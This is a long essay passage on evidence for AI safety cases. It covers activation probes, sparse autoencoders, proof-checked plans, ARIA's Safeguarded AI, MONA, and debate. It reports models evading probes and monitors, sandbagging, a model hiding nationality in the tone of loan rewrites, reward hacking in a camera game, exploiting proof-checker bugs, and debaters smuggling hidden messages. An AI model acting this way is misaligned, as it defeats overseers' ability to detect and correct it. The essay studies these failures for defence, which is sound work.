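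The numbers look worse when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs a probe on 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. The probe flags 95% of the harmful plans and 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful plans | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless plans | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. If each alarm takes twenty minutes to check, checking them all takes about 3,400 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. The company might well think catching 95 harmful plans is worth that time. But people tend to stop looking closely when they find that 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

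A second probe could recheck the plans flagged by the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first probe's, only about 100 false alarms would remain, but the number of missed harmful plans would rise from 5 to about 10.

For a safety case, the plans that the probe did not flag matter most. About one in 198,000 of them is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 before screening. This twentyfold improvement would be worth having for many systems, but it would not be enough if any one of the five missed plans could cause a catastrophe.

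These figures also assume that the harmful plans are like the ones used to measure the probe. A recall of 95%, meaning that the probe catches 95% of harmful cases, is hard to establish when real cases are scarce. If a probe catches 95 of 100 known examples of deception, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, even for examples of the same type. In most known examples, people instructed the model to deceive or arranged for it to do so, and nobody knows how much these examples resemble deception that a planner attempts without such prompting.

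Selecting models by a probe's results can make its miss rate much higher, as selection does for human reviewers. If training rewards a model for outputs that the probe does not flag, the model can learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. A probe is therefore most useful as evidence if developers keep it out of training and do not repeatedly use its results to choose between models.

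### Whether activations add anything to the text

A probe can be accurate and still be unnecessary. If the same information is in the plan or in the model's output, a safety case gains little from reading activations. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal safety signal helps:

1. See whether the model's output is enough. This means reading the probabilities the model gives to all its possible answers, not just the answer it happens to print.
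2. See whether the input is enough, by training a simple text classifier on the same labelled examples.
3. See whether the signal is still there when nobody has asked the model for a verdict.
4. Test the signal under the conditions of actual use, including how rare attacks are, how many cases people can review and what each mistake costs.

In one of Erramilli's tasks, the activations failed the first check. An open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read requests to an office assistant, such as to delete a file. Half of the requests went beyond what the user had permitted. A controller could block 10% of requests and refer another 10% to a person. This was not enough to stop every bad request, so it had to stop the most damaging ones.

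| What the controller used to rank requests | Average cost of its mistakes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it allowed every request) | 5.01 |
| A probe for unauthorised requests | 3.33 |
| The probe, weighted by how serious the request was | 2.16 |
| The request's text, weighted the same way | 2.03 |
| The model's output probabilities, weighted the same way | 1.74 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.74 |

The unweighted probe separated permitted from unpermitted requests perfectly, but it did badly because it treated reading a file without permission as being as urgent as deleting one. Weighting improved it, but the model's output probabilities, weighted the same way, did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. Erramilli added the comparisons with text and output after seeing the first results, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test, but they still show that the activations were not needed for this task.

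The probe also performed poorly on new kinds of request. It still ranked requests correctly within each kind, but its scores were higher for some kinds than for others, so a single threshold meant that most blocks and referrals fell on one kind. When both the action and the format were new, the probe caught 29% of unsafe requests, compared with 70% for the output probabilities.

In another task, the activations did add something. The models read solutions to programming problems, some of which contained a working backdoor, a hidden way to make the program misbehave. In the main comparison, backdoors made up 1% of the solutions and people could inspect 2%. There were about 15 backdoors in each simulated batch. The table gives the average number that got through:

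| What ranked the solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while the model only read the code | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Activations when asked for a verdict | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| A classifier trained on output probabilities | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| A classifier trained on the text | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The model's own rating, from a basic prompt | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |

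For each model, the best activation probe missed far fewer backdoors than the text classifier. When half of the solutions had backdoors, the difference almost disappeared, because nearly any method could fill the inspection list with real attacks. A test with an unrealistically high share of attacks would therefore not have shown the probes' advantage.

The results also show why a safety case for a new model could not rely on a probe's record on an earlier one. Reading activations without asking for a verdict worked best on Qwen2.5 but missed more than twice as many backdoors on Qwen3.5, where asking for a verdict worked much better. For each new model, developers would have to retrain the probe and validate their method of reading activations again.

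The activations came from a model reading somebody else's code, so these results are not evidence about a planner's motives. They show that a monitor's activations can contain information missing from its report, but not that an author's activations can reveal whether it intended the backdoor. The attacks were also fixed in advance rather than adapted to the probes. Erramilli says that even a signal that passes all four checks does not by itself establish deception or intent.

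### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would give better evidence for a safety case than ordinary probes, because their labelled features would show which concept triggered an alarm. In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those in training. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

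Erramilli's backdoor task gave similar results. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe on sparse autoencoder features missed about 9.1 backdoors, while a probe on the activations themselves missed 4.9. On Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 12.7 and 6.6, though this comparison is less fair because the autoencoder had been trained on an earlier stage of the model.

These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something people already know how to label. They are less relevant to exploration, such as Anthropic's search for what had changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because an ordinary probe can only detect concepts someone has already listed.

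### Whether the evidence meets the standard

Lee and colleagues list qualities that evidence in a safety case should have. Activation readings have trouble with all of them:

| Quality | Difficulty for activation readings |
|---|---|
| Independence | The networks in a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model they describe |
| Coverage | Auditors read some tokens and layers, and can miss a motive in the others |
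| Recency | A reading that works on one model can work much worse on its successor |
| Reproducibility | Outsiders need the model's weights or recorded activations |
| Representativeness | Researchers test most deception probes on deception that people arranged |

Behavioural tests also fall short on several of these. They are unrepresentative when the model can detect that it is being tested, and DeepMind's eleven awareness tests have poor coverage. It would be unfair to reject activation readings for faults that engineers accept in other evidence. It matters more whether activation readings and behavioural tests fail in the same cases.

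There is some reason to hope that behavioural tests and activation probes don't miss the same bad models. A model can sandbag by changing what it writes, and the Apollo probes still detected this in most cases. But those models had no reason to control their own activations. If a bad model represents its suspicion of a test in a form that the probe can't find, the behavioural test and the probe could both miss it.

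Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor other current methods are likely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several. A probe that reduces the rate of missed harm twentyfold is a good layer, provided that the other layers catch most of what it misses.

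Others hope for much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations good enough to calculate the chance of a rare failure from a network's weights. If either succeeded, white-box evidence could support a safety case's main claim. Until then, a company that waits for full understanding has to hold its models back or rely on other evidence.

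In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will probably fail to persuade people who did not produce it. Anyone can understand a transcript in which a model sabotages a safety test, but a sceptical executive can reasonably doubt a probe's score, particularly when believing it would mean withdrawing a profitable model.

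This is a strong objection to using activation readings by themselves, but they can still help investigators find evidence that others will accept. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic to mistranslated training examples that anyone with access to the data could recognise. A probe for sandbagging could do the same for DeepMind's case. If the probe raised an alarm during a stealth test, researchers could steer the model against whatever it had detected and run the test again. A much higher score would show, even to people who didn't trust the probe, that the model had been hiding an ability.

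A clean reading gives investigators no such lead. They can make it more convincing by planting hidden abilities in test models and counting how many the probe finds. Ideally, a separate team would plant them. Outside reviewers would also need to be able to repeat the work, which requires the model's weights, and companies restrict access to those. DeepMind's reviewers suggest controlled access for trusted outsiders when evidence must stay confidential. In their own review, they could not even establish which software surrounded the model.

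## Plans that come with a machine-checked proof

The planner would submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets a written specification. A small trusted program, the checker, would run on the reviewers' own computers and accept or reject the proof. If this works, nobody would need to examine a company's weights or its planner's activations.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from computer security. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) considers how a computer can safely run a program from someone its owner doesn't trust. A digital signature shows only who wrote the program, and even trusted authors make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. In Necula's scheme, the owner first publishes a safety policy stating what a program may do and what must be true when it finishes. The author then supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. Finding the proof may be slow and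 difficult, but checking it is quick, and a program that passes can run many times without further checks.

Suppose the water company lets an AI planner write the program that sets a pump's speed. The program receives a request x, which can be any whole number, and the policy requires a final speed from 0 to 80. The planner submits two lines:

1. If x is above 80, set x to 80.
2. If x is below 0, set x to 0.

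The checker works backwards through these lines from the required result, 0 ≤ x ≤ 80, and arrives at a condition for each case:

- If x > 80, then 0 ≤ 80 ≤ 80.
- If x < 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 80.
- For any other x, 0 ≤ x ≤ 80.

The planner must prove all three, which is easy here. For a program with a loop, the author must also supply a statement that stays true on every pass.

If a saboteur changes the first line to "set x to 90", the first condition becomes 0 ≤ 90 ≤ 80, which is false, so no proof exists and the checker rejects the program. If the saboteur writes 70 instead, the condition still holds and the altered program can pass, but it also obeys the policy. Necula makes the general point that if someone tampers with the code and it still passes, the new code is safe too. If the program passes, the speed will never exceed 80, whether the planner wrote it to please the engineers or to damage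 the pump.

The author's motives still matter for everything the policy leaves out. A program that always sets x to 0 also passes, but then the pump never turns. Necula's main example, a function that adds up a list of numbers, has the same limit. Its policy requires only that the function read no forbidden memory and return a whole number, so a version that always returned zero would pass. The guarantee about the result applies only if the function finishes, so one that ran forever could also pass.

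The company also has to trust the policy and the checker. A policy that contradicts itself is useless, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* shows how to ensure that policies are consistent, and how to reason about whether the computer that runs the code meets its own obligations under the policy.

### A guarantee about the world

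A pump-replacement plan affects the world outside the computer, so the checker needs a description of that world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which does the checker's job, establishes that the plan, or the system that makes it, meets the specification according to the world model. For the pump, the world model could be the equations for water in the town's pipes, and the specification could be that the hospital always gets at least 20 litres a second.

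The strongest guarantee is a proof that the plan never violates the specification in the model. Weaker guarantees include a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as the computer runs for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. They place ordinary tests near the bottom and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. They think level 10 is usually unnecessary, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length, and people can read that code instead of the proof.

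They say that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. This contradicts the view that assurance always needs white-box evidence.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody can prove anything useful about a large model's weights. Even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can handle, and treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. This is a serious problem for proving that a planner is safe, but it doesn't affect a checker that examines each plan, because a plan can be simple even if the network that produced it is complex.

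### What AI systems can already prove

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or one to two lines per working day. But verified software of this kind withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

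AI has made proofs much easier to produce. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library.

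Mathematicians have begun to accept proofs that nobody can read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean long, which he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared full confidence in it the next day. Nobody needed to read Claude's activations to check the proof. ARIA likewise says that people can gain speed from AI without having to trust it.

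That is true as long as the checker has no faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof. A mathematician is unlikely to run into such a bug by accident, but an AI system trained with rewards for accepted proofs might find and use it. The planner's motives then matter again, just as they do when reviewers have blind spots. Programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages so that one version can catch another's mistakes. This helps, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with voting programs gives reason not to assume that separate versions fail independently. The checker also needs hardware that the planner can't tamper with. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

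A more common danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people need to run certain tests on AI-generated Lean before relying on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet done so systematically.

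To trust a machine-checked proof of a famous theorem, people have to read only the statement and its definitions, which are short and familiar to many mathematicians. Software has no such statement until somebody writes one. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a program into Lean and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't show whether the program is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point doesn't depend on that. If the AI also writes the specification, people have to review it, and the AI may have chosen that specification because they would approve it.

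### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

The most ambitious attempt to apply the idea to plans in the physical world was ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

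In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would no longer develop specialised AI for this work because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from developing specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

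According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Early projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish as planned. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the politics around it, not because the proofs had failed. But the gatekeeper remains largely untested on plans for physical systems, where it is most in doubt.

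Dalrymple has also lowered his expectations. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* reported his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not come in time, and that the realistic course is to control and limit the damage.

Even in cybersecurity, ARIA's models leave out many kinds of attack. The funding call covers attacks that arrive as data over a wire, but excludes tricking staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on these excluded routes account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published in the 2026 hacking incidents would probably count as an attack through a supplier, so it would fall outside the model.

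ARIA also accepts that its teams' specifications may be incomplete. In each eight-week cycle, the teams spend six weeks building and verifying software, and then a separate team spends a week trying to break it. A verified product therefore still needs testing, mainly to find what the specification missed.

### A correct proof of an unsafe plan

In step seven of the pump plan, workers shut off the main pump and a temporary one delivers 50 litres a second. The surrounding streets use d litres a second, which is never more than 25. A closed valve, the old one, separates the main from a drained pipe. The world model treats a closed valve as letting nothing through, so the hospital's supply is

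h = 50 − d ≥ 50 − 25 = 25.

The specification requires at least 20, and the checker accepts the plan.

But the old valve seals properly only at high pressure. At the temporary pump's lower pressure, it leaks 8 litres a second into the drained pipe, and when the streets use their full 25, the hospital gets

50 − 25 − 8 = 17.

The hospital runs short even though every line of the proof is correct. The world model has no variable for the leak, so a better checker or a longer proof would not have helped.

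As with human reviewers, selecting plans that pass the check can make such errors more likely. Replacing the valve costs money and changes nothing in the model, so a planner that looks for the cheapest provable plan will keep the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so when a system optimises for it, so a stronger planner needs a more accurate specification.

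### Bounds, gauges and short plans

The engineers can repair the model without understanding the valve. They could let the leak be anything from 0 to 10 litres a second and require the proof to hold for every value. The worst case is then 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so the checker rejects the plan. A temporary pump that delivered 55 litres a second would barely pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same method for human behaviour. The model contains a set of things people might do, and the plan has to be safe for all of them.

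Someone still has to think of the leak and have grounds for the limit of 10. If the engineers know so little that they must allow for 30, they need a pump that delivers 75, and they may not have one. Wider bounds make a guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer plans can meet it.

Checking the plan while it runs can catch some of what the model omits. A gauge on the drained pipe would show water where the model predicts none, and the engineers could connect the tanker before the hospital ran short. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that watch for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup that can take over. Switching the system off is not always safe, for instance in a moving car. Ammann describes a similar arrangement in which the guarantee depends on a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller working together.

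Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of no error is 98.8% over twelve steps but only 37% over a thousand. To bring the risk for twelve steps below one in a million, ε has to be below about one in 12 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience would take about 36 million steps without an error. Even that record might not apply, because the planner's search may be more likely to select steps where the model is wrong.

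### When the world model is learned

People can write a good model of a town's pipes, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to produce the models for more complicated settings. At the weak end of their scale, the model is an opaque neural network that simulates the world.

The predictor in the vault problem is a network of this kind. A verifier could prove that its forecast shows a diamond whatever the thief does, but the proof would only be about images. To prove that the diamond itself stays in the vault, somebody has to find what represents the diamond in the network, which ARC's reporter was meant to do. People therefore have to read the world model, though they don't have to read the planner.

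The same thing can happen in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network recognises concepts that are hard to define, such as harm. They also consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and note that this would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore prefer world models that people can inspect, such as programs that a language model writes and experts audit. A world model could be much easier to understand than the planner that uses it, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. They say that whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question.

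Another option is to keep many candidate models, weighted by how well they fit the data. The data may not distinguish a model that tracks the diamond from one that tracks only what the camera shows, but the verifier could accept only plans that are safe in both. It would then reject a plan that swaps the diamond for a picture. This is much like ARC's idea of stopping a plan if any one of many reporters raises an alarm. The approach fails if every candidate model leaves out the diamond.

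### Biology, persuasion and markets

Dalrymple and colleagues give screening DNA sequences as an example. They describe the world model it would need in one line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease, but nobody has such a model. They acknowledge elsewhere that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that can be learned only from observation.

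Hatfield-Dodds uses a related proposal to argue that verification is overrated. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had suggested that DNA synthesis machines should have to produce a proof that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A narrower requirement is more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A computer can check a sequence against a list without knowing what the sequence does. But the strands for a new kind of protein factory would match nothing on the list, so the reviewers would learn little from this proof about the plan that worried Soares.

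Bounds on human behaviour work poorly for plans that depend on persuasion or markets. If the pump plan includes a notice asking residents to save water, a cautious model can reasonably assume that they all ignore it and turn on their taps, so the plan has to work without the notice. But an advertising campaign works only through people's reactions. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost nothing about the outcome can be proved, and if it allows only some, the proof depends on somebody's opinion of what people will do. A plan to trade shares has the same problem with other traders' responses.

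Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that a world model only moves the problem, since people then have to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and how.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They say the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works for uncertainty that someone has measured, like the range of the leak, but not for a variable nobody has thought of. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out plans complex enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be so, but the accurate model could exist only in the planner's activations, in a form nobody can audit.

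Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write a world model, because an engineer who reads "closed valves let nothing through" may remember that the old valve leaks, but it is a weaker reason to call the result a guarantee.

### Where a proof is enough

| Plan | What a proof can establish | What people must still establish another way |
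|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The theorem | That the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program that sets a pump's speed | The speed stays within limits | That the limits are right and the hardware works |
| Pump replacement | The hospital has water if the parts behave within stated bounds | The bounds, and that no important variable is missing |
| New DNA sequence | It matches no listed pathogen | What else it does |
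| Advertising campaign | It stays within budget | How people react |

People don't need evidence from the planner's activations for the theorem or the pump program, because they can write down everything they care about and the proof covers all of it. The pump replacement usually doesn't need it either, since engineers can inspect the valve, install a gauge and keep a tanker ready.

A proof can also cover a plan that defers choices, such as "build a lab, experiment, then decide", if every later step has to pass the checker before anyone carries it out. The planner can then choose anything within the limits. Limits on power use or network access are easy to enforce this way, but a limit on what the experiments may create is as hard to state as the safety of the DNA sequence.

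None of this helps if people bypass the checker. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at everything, and expects someone to connect any planning tool to a robot and let it act. Ammann lists as an open question how far her programme still depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. It might, partly because AI also helps write the models and specifications, and a checker cannot catch a harmful omission from them.

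For the DNA sequence and the advertising campaign, people now need other evidence about the world model instead of the plan. They can look for it in experiments, in the activations of a learned world model, or in the planner's activations, which may represent something the official model lacks. If the planner's activations during step seven showed that it expected the old valve to leak, the engineers could add the leak to the model and ask for a new proof.

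## Systems designed so that people can read every step

A machine-checked proof can show that a plan meets its specification, but not why the planner chose it. Some researchers want to build or train planners whose reasons are visible from the start, so that nobody has to recover them from activations. They would have people approve every small step, have AI systems argue in front of a judge, have planners do all their reasoning in text, or use networks simple enough to read.

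### Approving steps instead of results

Developers often train a planner by rewarding good results, however it reaches them. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising the process instead. People would divide a task into parts they understand and check the reasoning in each part. For example, a system that reviews the evidence on iron supplements could find the trials, judge the quality of each and combine the results. People could check every stage without already knowing the right answer.

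Stuhlmüller and Byun expected this to help with tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as long-range forecasts. A system trained this way would also have less to gain from gaming a measure of success. But they foresaw strong pressure to abandon the approach, because training all the parts together for the final result almost always improves the score. Such training also gradually changes what each part does, until nobody can interpret the parts separately.

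Checking each step is not enough if later results still reward earlier steps, according to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The planner then learns steps that look good and also set up a high score later, by whatever means. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes this link. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, favours the step that maximises

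r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

the reward for this step plus the rewards for all later ones. MONA favours the step that maximises

r₁ + A,

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next.

Suppose the water planner first reports on the old valve and later proposes what to do about it. A frank report earns 5 points. A vague one earns 4, but it leads the engineers to accept a cheaper plan, which earns 3 more. Ordinary training counts those 3 later points towards the report, so it favours the vague one by 7 to 5. MONA leaves them out and favours the frank one by 5 to 4.

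Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on invented loan applications, which a Gemini model handled in two stages. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own rewrite. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, which was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted that decision 70% of the time.

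With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalized it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that she had very little disposable income. People could read these rewrites in full and still miss that the decision depended on nationality.

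With MONA, the model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. The rewards for each stage were the same as before, but the reward for the decision no longer influenced how the model learned to write. The separation has to be strict, because the coded tone came back when the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each rewrite.

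If the method works, people have less need to search the activations for schemes that span several steps, because training did not reward such schemes. They still have to worry about each step, because the planner can gain by making it look better than it is. MONA therefore in effect trains the planner to predict approval, as the second water planner did. The protection comes from keeping the steps small enough for the overseer to judge well. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing a reward for scheming does not guarantee that the model won't scheme, since it may have picked up aims elsewhere in training.

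Systems trained with MONA lose some capability because the overseer's foresight is limited. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve the move beforehand, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

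Good approval is also hard to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small grid game that resembles the vault problem. A program has to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the box going in. The program can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and scoring twice.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
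| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's data. In the last row, the program didn't cheat, but it rarely did the job either, and a program that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so longer training could bring back the competence or the cheating.

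### Two AI systems argue before a judge

In debate, people rely on a second AI system to point out what is wrong with the first one's step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

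Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond their ability. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong count, and they split that half in the same way. After about 30 splits, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

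Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory. They assume the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle any problem in the class NP when one system submits an answer with supporting evidence, and any problem in the class PSPACE when two perfect players debate. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

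In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Debaters that revealed the pixels one at a time raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The task was simple, and the debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed.

Debate doesn't restrict how the debaters work internally, which Irving and colleagues consider an advantage because a safe system has to compete with unsafe ones. The main burdens are training and the judges' time. If debate works, engineers can judge a plan by the arguments about it, without learning how the planner found it. Debate might even bring out latent knowledge. If the planner's activations represent a leak in the old valve, a copy of the planner arguing the other side can win by mentioning it, provided the judge can confirm the leak.

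Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train systems, and they say a trained system can give its answer without holding the debate. The engineers would then have to trust that it answers as honestly when no opponent is there to object. They could avoid this by running a debate on every important plan.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater had practically unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of computing steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check, instead of expanding only the part in dispute. For a large program, that means explaining how and why every piece of the code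 works.

Debaters who expand only the disputed part also face the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even if both know it exists. This happened in early debate experiments, although the researchers were not trying to produce it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each one is true, rather than pick out the false one. Alice must then name a subclaim whose probability he has set too high or too low.

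To see how this helps, suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims that must all be true, and one is false, but neither side can tell which. Bob gives each of them 99%. Alice cannot show that he is wrong about any particular one, and if we treat the subclaims as independent, his figures imply that the whole argument holds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

So Alice does not establish her claim. But an honest Alice could lose in the same way. If all 100 subclaims are true but the judge cannot reliably tell 99% from certainty, her argument also gets a probability of only 37%.

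The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, which small changes in the probabilities cannot overturn. An argument that needed any 60 of the 100 subclaims would be stable. If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. These results are theorems about idealised players. The way an earlier draft defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

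The protocol suits the water company's problem fairly well. If neither debater knows how the old valve behaves at low pressure, Bob can give "the valve will hold" a modest probability. Alice cannot show that this is unreasonable, and the engineers learn that they have to test the valve.

Debaters can pursue other aims even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a version of the 2023 protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. Where 50% is correct, a debater could report 50.1% or 49.9% and use the difference to send a message unrelated to the debate. Each report carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this trick but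 doesn't rule out others. A debater using ordinary language has far more freedom, because it can choose which true arguments to make and in what order. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict without learning why the debater chose those arguments.

### Reasoning that has to pass through text

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "open agency" for building a fairly transparent agent from opaque parts. He compares it to a corporation. An outsider can't read the employees' brains but can follow the company's plans by reading its memos, if those memos really determine what the company does. A planner could likewise consist of several language models that pass each other notes, or of one model that reasons in a chain of thought.

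How much the written steps reveal depends on what a model can do without writing. In a standard language model, each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so information passes between tokens through these computations as well as through the text. But the information in these computations moves only up through the layers, so a model with 80 layers can take at most 80 steps that build on one another before it has to write something down.

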